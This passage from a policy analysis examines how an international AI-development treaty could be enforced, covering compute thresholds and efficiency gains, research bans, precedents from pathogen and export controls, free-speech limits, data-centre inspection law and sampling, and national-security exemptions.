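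The logs could be false too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes stronger checks. Inspectors could rerun parts of the training to see whether they get the declared result, and use power meters to test whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did. The study concludes that cheats could probably get around the technical checks until researchers improve them substantially. Interviews and whistleblower programmes are closer to ready, but they depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. The study also deals with thousands of chips running for months, so its methods may not work for a few dozen. For now, regulators mostly have to trust the developer. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check the figures that companies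 report.

A national law would also need to add up the compute used in successive training runs on the same model. Otherwise, a developer could file five applications to train an old model further, each for 9 × 10^22 FLOP and so below the 10^23 ceiling for further training.

### How efficiency gains would wear down the thresholds

Licensing would not apply to anyone with sixteen or fewer H100s, on the assumption that they can't do much harm. Running in FP8 at half utilisation, sixteen H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP. The draft counts an FP8 operation as a full operation, so a developer can't stay under a threshold by lowering the precision.

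But the ban is meant to limit what models can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. After two years, what once took 10^24 FLOP would take 1.1 × 10^23, or 81 days on the same sixteen chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year, which would cut the time to 20 days. The table projects both trends and gives the cluster limit that would keep the training time at two years.

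| Years of progress | Days on sixteen H100s, threefold gain | Cluster limit needed, threefold gain | Days on sixteen H100s, sixfold gain | Cluster limit needed, sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 731 | 16 | 731 | 16 |
| 1 | 244 | 5.3 | 122 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 81 | 1.8 | 20 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.07 |

The cluster limits are in H100-equivalents. At 2025 prices, chips at the new limit after two years would cost about $56,000 if the gain were threefold a year, or $14,000 if it were sixfold, instead of $500,000. Two high-end gaming cards would exceed the lower of these limits. Besides data centres and well-funded laboratories, small companies and university departments would need licences, and eventually so would people with gaming computers. The number of licensees is unknown, but no regulator could inspect them all. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer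 computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

The Technical Body could instead keep the cluster limit and lower the training thresholds, but the same owners would then have to submit more applications. After two years of sixfold annual gains, the equivalent of 10^22 FLOP would be 2.8 × 10^20, which sixteen H100s reach in about five hours. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve jobs that people now run overnight. If the Technical Body changed neither limit, what once took 10^24 FLOP would take less than 10^22 after 4.2 years of threefold annual gains or 2.6 years of sixfold ones. Nobody has to report anything below 10^22 FLOP.

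This is why the draft also bans research into more efficient training. A cap on operations alone would let ability keep rising through better methods, and the gains are sometimes sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Another improvement of that size would shorten the two years to about 100 days, perhaps with no warning to the regulator.

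The table may underestimate how well an effective treaty would work, because it assumes that research continues as before. The gains from research may also be smaller on sixteen chips than in the large runs that companies care about. If a research ban cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, then after two years the run would still take about 325 days. The licensing system therefore depends heavily on a research ban, which would be harder to enforce than the licences.

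### Laws that start at 10^26 FLOP

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI ceiling. Capable models can be trained with far less. Scher and colleagues counted two 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, as near the frontier at the time, though training them took only about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, at most a twentieth of the laws' threshold.

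A company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a covered developer under the California law, even if its other models fall below it. But duties tied to individual models, such as publishing a report at release, would not apply to the smaller models.

The EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk is lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26. The argument for raising it is that the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, including unremarkable ones. Efficiency gains have the opposite effect, since they allow more capable models to fall below the threshold. Because both trends are happening at once, raising or lowering the threshold fixes one problem and worsens the other.

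One reply is to regulate models by what they can do. This fits the purpose of the law better, and it works reasonably well as a condition for release, but it works badly as a condition for starting a training run because there is no model to test yet. A regulator could test the model at intervals and halt the run if it passed some level, as the MIRI draft allows, but that relies on the tests detecting the danger in time, and a late result is little use if the danger is superintelligence.

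Another option is to regulate companies, with a law that covers every model from any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research or computing, however little compute each model takes. Spending is easier to check than FLOP, and a company could not escape its duties by adopting a more efficient training method. California already does this in part by reserving its stricter duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But revenue is a poor measure for a treaty, because a new laboratory can raise billions before it sells anything, and a large company can train through a subsidiary unless the law counts the whole group.

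For laws aimed at the leading laboratories, a spending test combined with tests of a model's abilities before release seems to be the best fix. But an AI treaty also has to cover a small group with forty chips and almost no budget. A spending test would miss that group, and an ability test would catch it only after training had begun. For such groups, the regulator would still have to count chips and FLOP, and lower the limits as training became more efficient.

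## Universities and individual researchers

Rules on knowledge are harder to enforce than rules on hardware. A chip has a physical location, draws power and comes from one of a few factories, whereas a better training method may fit in a few pages, can be copied for free and remains known to everyone who has read it. Discovering such a method can also take very little hardware. The eight researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 trained the larger version in three and a half days on one machine with eight chips. The run took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, far below the level at which the MIRI draft requires any oversight.

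### The research ban in the MIRI draft

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research: methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training outside monitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and designs for better ones. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery, remains legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

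A Research Controls division within the Technical Body would classify restricted research as either controlled or banned, and could later move the boundary between the two. Parties would monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent banned research, and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, so a professor could break the rules by giving a lecture on it.

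Article IX requires each party to have a domestic agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near the boundary of restricted research, tells them where it lies and penalises those who cross it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they are employed and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Another version of Article IX, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also provide for monitoring researchers' "whereabouts".

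The agency must also run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. Suppose a doctoral student working on medical scans finds that her method halves the computation needed to train any model. Her project was legal when she started it, and nobody else knows the result. She is unlikely to report it if she expects a penalty or the loss of her thesis, and Article IX doesn't guarantee immunity. Penalties would also hinder interviews, because American researchers could refuse to answer incriminating questions unless prosecutors gave them immunity.

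### How many people it would cover

Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. They added up the people credited on six models, from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, and got 2,708. They nearly doubled that total to allow for Anthropic, xAI and other companies that don't publish such lists. Some people on the lists probably did work that a treaty would not restrict. But the lists date from 2024 and 2025 and the companies have grown since, so the estimate is probably too low. The group that matters most may be much smaller. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

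The draft cites no source for its other main estimate, about 70,000 attendees at top AI conferences. The figure is plausible as a total, since the largest conference, NeurIPS, drew more than 15,000 people in 2024. But adding up attendance across conferences counts some people several times and misses those who attended none.

The smaller estimate leaves out universities, so it would suit a regulator that only wanted to watch companies. But universities also produce the kind of research the draft would ban. For example, FlashAttention, a 2022 method that greatly speeds up one of the main steps in training, came mostly from a group at Stanford.

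Interviewing this many people looks feasible. A team of two officials holding four interviews a week would see about 200 researchers a year, so 25 teams could cover 5,000 people and 350 could cover 70,000. It would be harder to find interviewers who could tell when a researcher was hiding something, because most people with that expertise would be on the interview list.

Neither estimate includes AI systems that do research. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement is outdated, since AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. The draft would let people keep running existing models, so one researcher could do work that used to need a team.

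### How the United States polices pathogen research

The Federal Select Agent Program already oversees a group of about this size. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it to control work with listed pathogens and toxins such as anthrax, Ebola and ricin. Before starting work, a laboratory must register, describe what it plans to do, name everyone who will have access and pass an inspection. The FBI checks each person's records, and the clearance lasts three years.

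The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations, 36% of them academic, and 8,902 people with clearance at the end of 2024, according to its annual report. That year it carried out 196 inspections, barred 18 people from access, and suspended or revoked no registrations. It referred one organisation for possible fines over its inventory and records, and notified the FBI of 14 security matters, eight of which involved poor record-keeping. For 2025, the program counted 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them on time. Inspectors found two problems that needed immediate action, according to APHIS, the Agriculture Department's inspection service.

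The small number of sanctions could mean that laboratories obey the rules or that inspectors miss violations. The first seems more likely, since laboratories reported no thefts in 2024 and none of the accidental releases made anyone ill. A university that loses its registration also loses the research, so it has good reason to watch its own staff.

A treaty agency would find parts of this system hard to copy. Biologists can look up whether an organism is on the list, but an AI researcher would have to judge whether a method might "significantly increase model capabilities". Pathogen laboratories also need approval when they change what they study, and in 2024 the program approved 677 new or modified research objectives. AI researchers change direction far more often. Reviews can also be slow. Two organisations that applied for registration in 2019 were still waiting at the start of 2024.

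The MIRI draft relies heavily on whistleblowers, and the program's experience with them is not encouraging. The two departments' confidential hotlines have received no more than five reports a year since 2015, though there may have been little to report.

### The laboratory in Reedley

Registration does little to catch a laboratory that never applies. In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse that was supposed to be vacant. Inside she found thousands of vials, some labelled HIV, and about 1,000 mice. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab* found that the business was not listed as a licensed laboratory. The officer told the FBI, which closed its inquiry about two months later because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the site. Local officials searched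 the building under a warrant in March 2023.

According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the CDC identified at least 20 potentially infectious agents from the labels but refused to test the samples. Newsweek reported in 2023 that the CDC disputed the committee's criticism. HIV and malaria, two of the agents on the labels, are not on the select agent list, so the operator may never have had to register with the select agent program, though nobody can be sure without tests. A treaty agency with a list of banned methods would have the same trouble with a method that nobody had thought to list.

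The case has moved slowly. A federal court convicted the lab's operator, Jia Bei Zhu, on 12 counts, including conspiracy, fraud and lying to the Food and Drug Administration, and scheduled his sentencing for December 14, 2026, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). State officials did not go in to clear out the remaining material until November 9, nearly four years after the lab was discovered, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

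By then police had searched a second suspected laboratory, in a Las Vegas house, after a tip in early 2026. They found refrigerators containing vials of unknown liquids, and officials linked the house to the owner of the Reedley laboratory, AP reported. Reedley's city manager said anyone doing a Google records search could have made the connection, according to the Fresno Bee's *A biolab was found in Vegas* (2026). Both discoveries depended on someone outside the regulatory system noticing something.

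Searching harder outside the register can harm people who have done nothing wrong. In July 2026 the FBI and hazmat crews went to the home of an 18-year-old graduate in Irvine, California, who was doing independent cancer research. It was the second such response that year (Silva, 2026, *FBI swarms Irvine teen scientist's 2nd home after rental house raid*). The family's lawyer called it a misunderstanding over legal chemicals. An agency looking for secret AI research would probably make more mistakes of this kind, because its suspects would own ordinary computers.

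### Sharing knowledge with foreign researchers

American export law already applies to conversations on campus. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country, known as a deemed export, and may require a licence. Permanent residents are exempt. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic applied much the same idea to the company's foreign employees.

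Universities usually assign compliance to an export control office, which screens projects and visitors and applies for licences. When a project involves controlled technology, the office writes a plan to keep the work in locked rooms and on restricted computer accounts. Employers who sponsor certain foreign workers must state on the visa petition whether the job requires an export licence.

Most academics never deal with deemed-export rules, because the rules exempt fundamental research, meaning research that the university is free to publish and intends to. An AI treaty could not keep that exemption, because publishing a banned training method would make it available to everyone at once. The treaty would therefore need controls most on open research. It would also have to cover citizens, who are not subject to deemed-export rules.

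Compliance depends on professors consulting their university's export office and following its advice. J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, let Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with restricted data on military drones although a university export official had warned him. A court sentenced him to four years in prison in 2009, under the stricter rules for military technology. The Government Accountability Office visited nine universities for a 2020 review and found gaps in some of their training, risk assessments and internal audits. Physical exports are easier to trace than conversations because they leave shipping records. Princeton, for example, reported itself for 37 unlicensed shipments of animal pathogens and paid $54,000 in 2021. Nobody knows how often researchers break the rules in conversation.

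### Free speech and academic freedom

Congress could probably forbid researchers to run certain experiments, but it would have more trouble forbidding them to describe the results. This is because the First Amendment protects scientific speech, and American courts are especially hostile to orders that block publication in advance.

The government came closest to winning such a case in 1979. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, based on unclassified sources. A federal judge blocked publication in March. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The order delayed the article by about half a year but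 did not keep the information secret. No higher court ruled on whether the secrecy rule was constitutional.

The litigation over Daniel Bernstein's encryption program is a closer parallel to AI. Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the program's source code in the 1990s. The government classed encryption software as a munition and told him he needed a licence. A federal judge held in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals panel ruled for him in 1999 by two votes to one. The full court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, the government loosened its rules, and the case ended without a binding precedent. Other appeals courts have since agreed that the First Amendment covers code, but one of them upheld limits on software that breaks copy protection because the limits targeted what the software does. Training code also does something when run,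 so a narrow restriction on it might survive.

The panel objected mainly to how much discretion officials had. The licensing rules set no firm limits on what officials could decide or how long they could take, and gave applicants no proper way to appeal to a court. A Research Controls division that could change which research is banned would invite the same objection. An American statute would be more likely to survive a challenge if it defined the banned methods narrowly, gave officials a few weeks to decide and allowed a quick appeal to a judge.

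There is some precedent for restricting teaching. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train foreign terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills. But the ruling covered help given in coordination with those groups, which is very different from a lecture to undergraduates.

European law protects academic freedom explicitly but accepts some bans on research. Germany's constitution declares research and teaching free, yet since the early 1990s German law has made it a crime to create human embryos for research. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing a paper on bird flu. He applied under protest and got the licence within days. A court upheld the requirement, but an appeals court later set that ruling aside on procedural grounds.

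### Rules on funding and publication

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start with funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. This reasoning is persuasive in the case of universities. Doctoral students need publications to get hired and usually depend on someone's grant, so few would spend years on a method they could neither fund nor publish. Governments can also attach conditions to their grants much more freely than they can ban speech. In 1975, biologists meeting in Asilomar, California, agreed to avoid the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. The National Institutes of Health then made similar guidelines a condition of its grants, and most laboratories followed them.

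Neither method works well on companies. They pay for frontier research themselves and already keep many of their best methods secret. Private or local money can also replace public grants. After President Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research in 2001, California voters approved $3 billion in state bonds for stem-cell research in 2004. A government would therefore need to combine grant conditions for universities with licences and auditors for companies.

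Some researchers may quit or lose their jobs because of the treaty. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, dealt with a similar problem by paying former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $500,000 a year each would cost $2.5 billion a year, which governments that believe the danger is real could afford.

Money and professional norms would still not stop everyone. He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, defied a norm that nearly every other scientist in his field respected. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and kept quiet. An AI agency would need people in that position to report to it, so the relationships it builds under Article IX could matter more than its penalties.

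## Powers to enter and inspect private data centres

Registers, customer checks and training reports are of little use if nobody can verify them on site. The MIRI draft assumes that governments can do this, since it requires continuous monitoring at declared data centres and access to suspected sites within a day. But companies own most data centres, and in the United States a company can usually keep officials out until a judge approves the visit. American chemical plants are the closest working example, because foreign inspectors already visit them under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

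### A chemical inspection from notice to report

Suppose an American plant makes several hundred tonnes a year of an industrial chemical that could also be used in weapons. An inspection begins when the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) tells the US government that it has selected the plant. The Code of Federal Regulations requires 120 hours' notice before inspectors reach this kind of plant. Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the government should notify the owner in writing within six hours, giving the dates, the reason for the selection and the inspectors' names.

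The owner then has four hours to consent. If it doesn't, the Commerce Department seeks a warrant, according to the export control bureau's rules, *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*. Commerce officials lead the visit and escort the foreign team, accompanied by an FBI agent. The law bars staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal workplace safety agency from joining, presumably so that owners don't have to fear fines under unrelated laws.

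Managers brief the team for up to three hours. The inspectors can then tour the plant, take photographs, interview staff and read records going back to the start of the previous calendar year. The Commerce Department can also demand copies. If the inspectors want a chemical sample, the owner decides who takes it, and no sample may leave the country for analysis. The inspection lasts up to 24 hours. Within 24 hours after it ends, the inspectors go through their written preliminary findings with the managers and the American escorts. The escorts consider the company's views before they comment officially.

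Inspectors at a data centre could count chips, check serial numbers against a register of chips, and compare the operator's logs with its electricity use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that governments could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most technical methods need years of development.

The confidentiality rules for chemical inspections would be harder to apply to data centres. American law puts research data, personnel data and most sales data off limits unless the chemical treaty requires them. In a challenge inspection, which another party requests at short notice, the host may even cover its computers and log them off. This barely hinders a chemical inspector, but an inspector at a data centre would need to examine the computers.

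The MIRI draft instead relies on supervised access, with a log of who has seen what and a ban on taking data or storage devices away. Baker and colleagues propose small computer clusters that both sides have physically secured. Inspectors could use one to rerun part of a declared job without giving either side a copy of the model, but nobody has built a cluster for this purpose yet.

Cloud customers have their own privacy rights, which further complicate inspections. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars American cloud providers from voluntarily giving customers' files to the government, so a provider's consent to an inspection would not cover those files. An implementing law could let inspectors routinely see usage logs but require a separate warrant for a customer's code or data.

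### When the owner refuses

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to three that a business owner could turn away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant, even though an act of Congress authorised the inspection. The inspector had asked in September 1975 to see the work area of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the company, which had come up in the agency's selection process. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant and refused entry when the inspector had none.

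Inspectors need an administrative warrant, which is fairly easy to get. They only have to show that the agency chose the site under a reasonable, neutral plan, whereas police normally have to show probable cause, meaning good reason to believe they will find evidence of a crime. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspection can still be a surprise. The Court expected most businesses to consent to inspections without one.

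The U.S. Supreme Court left an exception to the warrant requirement for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners know when they enter the trade that officials will inspect them. The exception already covered liquor and firearms dealers when the Court extended it to mines in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). The Court added vehicle scrapyards in 1987. In 2015 it refused to add hotels and noted that it had recognised only those four industries.

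Data centres would probably not qualify today for the exception that allows warrantless inspections of closely regulated businesses, but a treaty law could change that. In *Dewey*, the Court gave more weight to how thorough and regular the regulation was than to how old it was, remarking that otherwise a new industry as dangerous as nuclear power could never qualify. A licensing law that fixes how often inspectors come and what they may examine would have a reasonable chance of meeting this test for large AI data centres, and a weaker one for a university server room. A government with 120 days to register its clusters should not depend on winning this argument in court, since *Barlow's* took more than two and a half years.

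Congress has avoided most of this dispute in its treaty laws by requiring consent or a warrant. Under the U.S. Code, the owner of a chemical plant may refuse a routine inspection "for any reason or no reason". A judge must then promptly issue an administrative warrant if the government shows, among other things, that the plant is subject to inspection and that the OPCW selected it properly. A similar law covers the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) access to more places than ordinary nuclear safeguards do. *Title 22* of the U.S. Code allows a warrant for these visits if there is specific evidence that a company's report is wrong or incomplete, or if the site was selected under a neutral plan.

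Owners have little chance to object before a warrant is issued, because the judge normally hears only the government. They can ask a court to cancel the warrant, or they can contest the search afterwards. For demands for records, however, the Supreme Court held in the hotel case that an owner must be able to have a neutral official review the demand before facing a penalty for refusing it.

Wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection is illegal under both treaty laws. The nuclear law sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each day of obstruction, and the company can request a hearing first. At 2025 prices, $25,000 would rent 350 to 520 H100s for a day, so a large AI developer could easily afford to keep inspectors out for a month.

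### Access within 24 hours

Under the MIRI draft, a party must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling a challenge inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets a much slower timetable, because the host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands and can then spend days negotiating the boundary of the site. The host must allow as much access as it can, taking account of its constitutional rules on searches, but it can't use those rules to conceal a violation. The MIRI article on challenge inspections makes no allowance for constitutional rules, so the United States would break the treaty if a judge took more than 24 hours to authorise the search.

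| Inspection | Time before access | What the US government needs if the owner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Routine visit to most declared chemical plants | 120 hours' notice | Administrative warrant |
| Chemical challenge inspection | Up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country | Criminal warrant based on probable cause |
| Ordinary IAEA visit under the Additional Protocol | Usually 24 hours' notice | Administrative warrant |
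| IAEA visit at very short notice | Two hours or less | Nothing, if the Fourth Amendment permits |
| MIRI challenge inspection | 24 hours after the council's call | Not specified |

The United States could probably meet the 24-hour deadline for a registered data centre without violating the Fourth Amendment. The Additional Protocol already sets a similar deadline, and federal judges can approve warrants by telephone. The government would need a standard warrant application and a judge on call.

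An unregistered building is harder to inspect. If Congress copied the chemical weapons law, the government would need a criminal warrant and would have to show the judge the evidence from the country that requested the inspection. The MIRI draft requires only "credible information". A Chinese satellite image of an unusually warm warehouse might meet that standard but fall short of the probable cause needed for a warrant. If the evidence came from an informant, Beijing might refuse to share it with an American court. Congress could set a lower standard, as it did for nuclear sites, but courts might not accept it for a building whose owner had never applied for a licence. Twenty-four hours should be enough if the evidence is strong, but weak evidence might prevent the inspection altogether.

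The United States could avoid the deadline by delaying its vote until it had the warrant, because the Executive Council can call a challenge inspection only by consensus. But the same rule would let the United States and China each block any challenge inspection on its own territory. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it within 12 hours, though no party requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. The US president can also refuse a chemical inspection on national-security grounds. A country without a seat on the MIRI council, such as France, could not delay an inspection by withholding its vote, so it would need a fast court procedure more than the United States would.

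The draft also lets officials from another party search people and vehicles leaving the site during the 24 hours. The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts people and their private cars from such searches. In the United States, a warrant to search a building doesn't generally let officers search everyone who leaves it, and the draft's searches could start before a judge had issued any warrant. The simplest remedy would be to limit the searches to freight, though officials could then find a rack of chips being removed but not a storage drive in an employee's pocket.

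Watching the exits would not protect digital evidence, because an operator could erase a model in minutes or send it elsewhere over the network. An implementing law should therefore require the operator to preserve its logs and stored models from the moment the government contacts it. At registered sites, the operator could also send copies of the logs to secure storage every day, so that less evidence would be lost if it erased the originals.

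### Resident inspectors, occasional visits and remote access

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, an example Scher and colleagues mention in support of continuous monitoring. The plant gives the inspectors an office and the same access as its own employees, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Operators accept this as a condition of their licence, so inspectors don't need a warrant each day. The commission normally moves inspectors after seven years at most, partly to stop them getting too close to the people they inspect.

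Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The acid had leaked for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. A banned training run would be even harder to spot by walking around, because a rack of chips looks much the same whatever it is doing. A resident inspector at a data centre would need access to the software that assigns jobs to chips, and enough engineering knowledge to tell when its records were false.

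American slaughterhouses, another precedent in the MIRI commentary, cannot operate unless a federal inspector is present. The draft similarly requires on-site inspectors to approve monitored training runs, which gives the company a strong reason to let them in. But resident inspectors make sense only at the largest data centres, so a treaty that covers clusters as small as seventeen chips would have to rely on visits for most of its sites.

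International inspectors rarely visit British chemical plants. The United Kingdom received five routine OPCW inspections in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Two were at the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down and three were at industrial sites. One of the industrial inspections included laboratory analysis of samples. None of the five left any issue unresolved. The department contacts about 350 organisations a year for information, and around 75 filed the kinds of declaration that lead to industrial inspections. At the 2025 rate, each of these organisations would be inspected about once every 25 years. The country received one inspection in 2022.

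That may be enough to build confidence between governments that mostly trust each other's chemical industries, but it would not deter a company that expected a large profit from a single illegal training run.

The European Commission relies mainly on documents and remote testing. Under the EU AI Act, it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, appoint independent experts and require access to a model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. The act's provisions on these models don't give the Commission a power to enter a data centre, so although it could examine a model it knew about, it could not count the chips on site.

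These enforcement powers are four months old, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. It is too early to tell how well the powers work against a company that resists. EU competition law offers a tougher precedent. European Commission officials can arrive unannounced, copy business records and seal rooms overnight. In 2008 the Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million because someone had broken a seal during an inspection.

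### How many machines to check

Inspectors can't examine every chip in a large data centre, but a random sample can tell them a lot. Suppose a share *f* of the machines is in breach. One random check misses the breach with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* checks all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore about:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of machines are in breach, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding one. The total number of machines hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The odds improve when the total is smaller, so if ten of 1,000 machines are in breach, 300 checks have about a 97% chance. Rarer violations need far more checks. If only 0.1% of machines are in breach, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000 checks.

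The same formula applies to records of chip use. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes roughly 280,000 H100-hours, as calculated earlier. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, that is about 0.3% of a year's chip-hours, so inspectors would need to check about 940 randomly chosen chip-hours for a 95% chance of sampling the run at least once. With 100,000 chips, they would need to check about 9,400. A large company can therefore hide a run of a given size more easily than a small one can, unless inspectors concentrate on long jobs that use many chips at once.

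These figures assume that inspectors recognise every violation they check. If they recognise only half, 300 checks at a 1% violation rate have a 78% chance of detecting at least one violation, instead of 95%.

The formula also assumes that every machine or record is equally likely to be chosen, whatever the operator does. Several things can undermine this:

- Advance notice gives the operator time to clean up. Five days is ample for moving a few racks or rewriting a log.
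- An operator who chooses which hall to show, or supplies the list from which inspectors draw the sample, can leave out the machines in breach. Undeclared sites are never on the list at all.
- Violations are often grouped together. If all the illegal chips are in one room, 300 checks in another room find nothing, however randomly the inspectors pick machines there.
- Chips can move between visits. A company with two sites could shift the same hardware back and forth so that each count matched the register.

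Inspectors can reduce these problems by drawing the sample themselves after they arrive, checking sites simultaneously and sealing the racks they have counted. They should also compare the operator's list with invoices and electricity bills before relying on it.

Random selection also has a legal advantage. An administrative warrant requires a neutral plan, and a computer draw is good evidence of one. The American chemical law requires random selection for many plants, although the draw gives weight to geography and to what the OPCW knows about each site. The same law in effect limits routine inspections of those plants to 20 a year nationwide. If 1% of the plants were in breach and each plant was equally likely to be selected, 20 inspections would have an 18% chance of reaching at least one plant in breach.

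## Exemptions for military and intelligence programmes

Officials who can enter a commercial data centre may have no right to enter a military one. Many laws and treaties contain a national-security exemption, a clause that excludes military, intelligence or other sensitive activity from a rule. How much such a clause weakens a treaty depends on how broadly it is worded, who can invoke it and whether anyone can overrule them. Two AI agreements and two older arms control regimes differ widely on these points.

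| Rule | Who invokes the exemption | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | The company or agency concerned, with no duty to notify anyone | Courts, if a case reaches them |
| Council of Europe AI convention, Article 3 | Each party | No treaty body can overrule a party, though human rights courts can hear some complaints |
| US chemical weapons law | The president | The law names nobody |
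| Nuclear safeguards agreements, paragraph 14 | The state, after informing the IAEA | The IAEA's board, though members dispute its powers |

### The two AI exemptions

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, a law firm's copy of the text, shows that the exemption holds for any type of entity, including private contractors. While legislators were drafting the act, ECNL (2022), a European civil-society group, asked whether it would cover a system that a company built on its own initiative to sell only to armed forces. The final wording suggests that the act does not cover such a system.

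The legislators had some legal reason for this, since Recital 24 of the act points out that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states. But *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the clause contravenes earlier EU case law. In 2020, for example, the EU's top court held that privacy law still applied when governments made telecoms companies hand over customer data for national security.

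The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. A system sold to both banks and armies is still covered by the act, and a military system becomes subject to the act once someone uses it for civilian purposes. This rule is reasonable for a law about products, but it would be little help to a treaty that limits training, because the training would be over before any civilian use began.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, extends the duties of public authorities to companies working for them under contract, according to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). But a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, whoever carries them out. A company that screens phone records for an intelligence service may therefore not be covered, even though one that screens benefit claims for a ministry is. The convention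 excludes national defence altogether, using wording from the Council's founding statute.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national-security clause a "blanket exemption". ECNL (2023) had objected during the negotiations that older human rights treaties cover national security but allow governments to restrict rights when the restriction is provided for by law, necessary and proportionate. Exempt work is still subject to those treaties, but not to the convention's own requirements, such as assessing an AI system's risks.

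### The president's power to refuse inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no military exemption. It bans armed forces from having chemical weapons and opens their laboratories to inspection. But Congress let the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security. This provision of the U.S. Code doesn't require evidence or assign anyone to review the decision, and it applies to private plants as well as military bases. The president can also reject individual inspectors, and the law expressly bars courts from reviewing those objections.

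The president must report to Congress every year on the inspections that took place. The report does not clearly have to include inspections that were refused, though the country that requested one would know about the refusal.

American arms control specialists warned that other parties would claim the same right. There is no public record of a president using the power, so nobody knows how the other parties would react. An AI treaty that relied on frequent inspections would test such a clause much sooner.

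### Fuel for nuclear submarines

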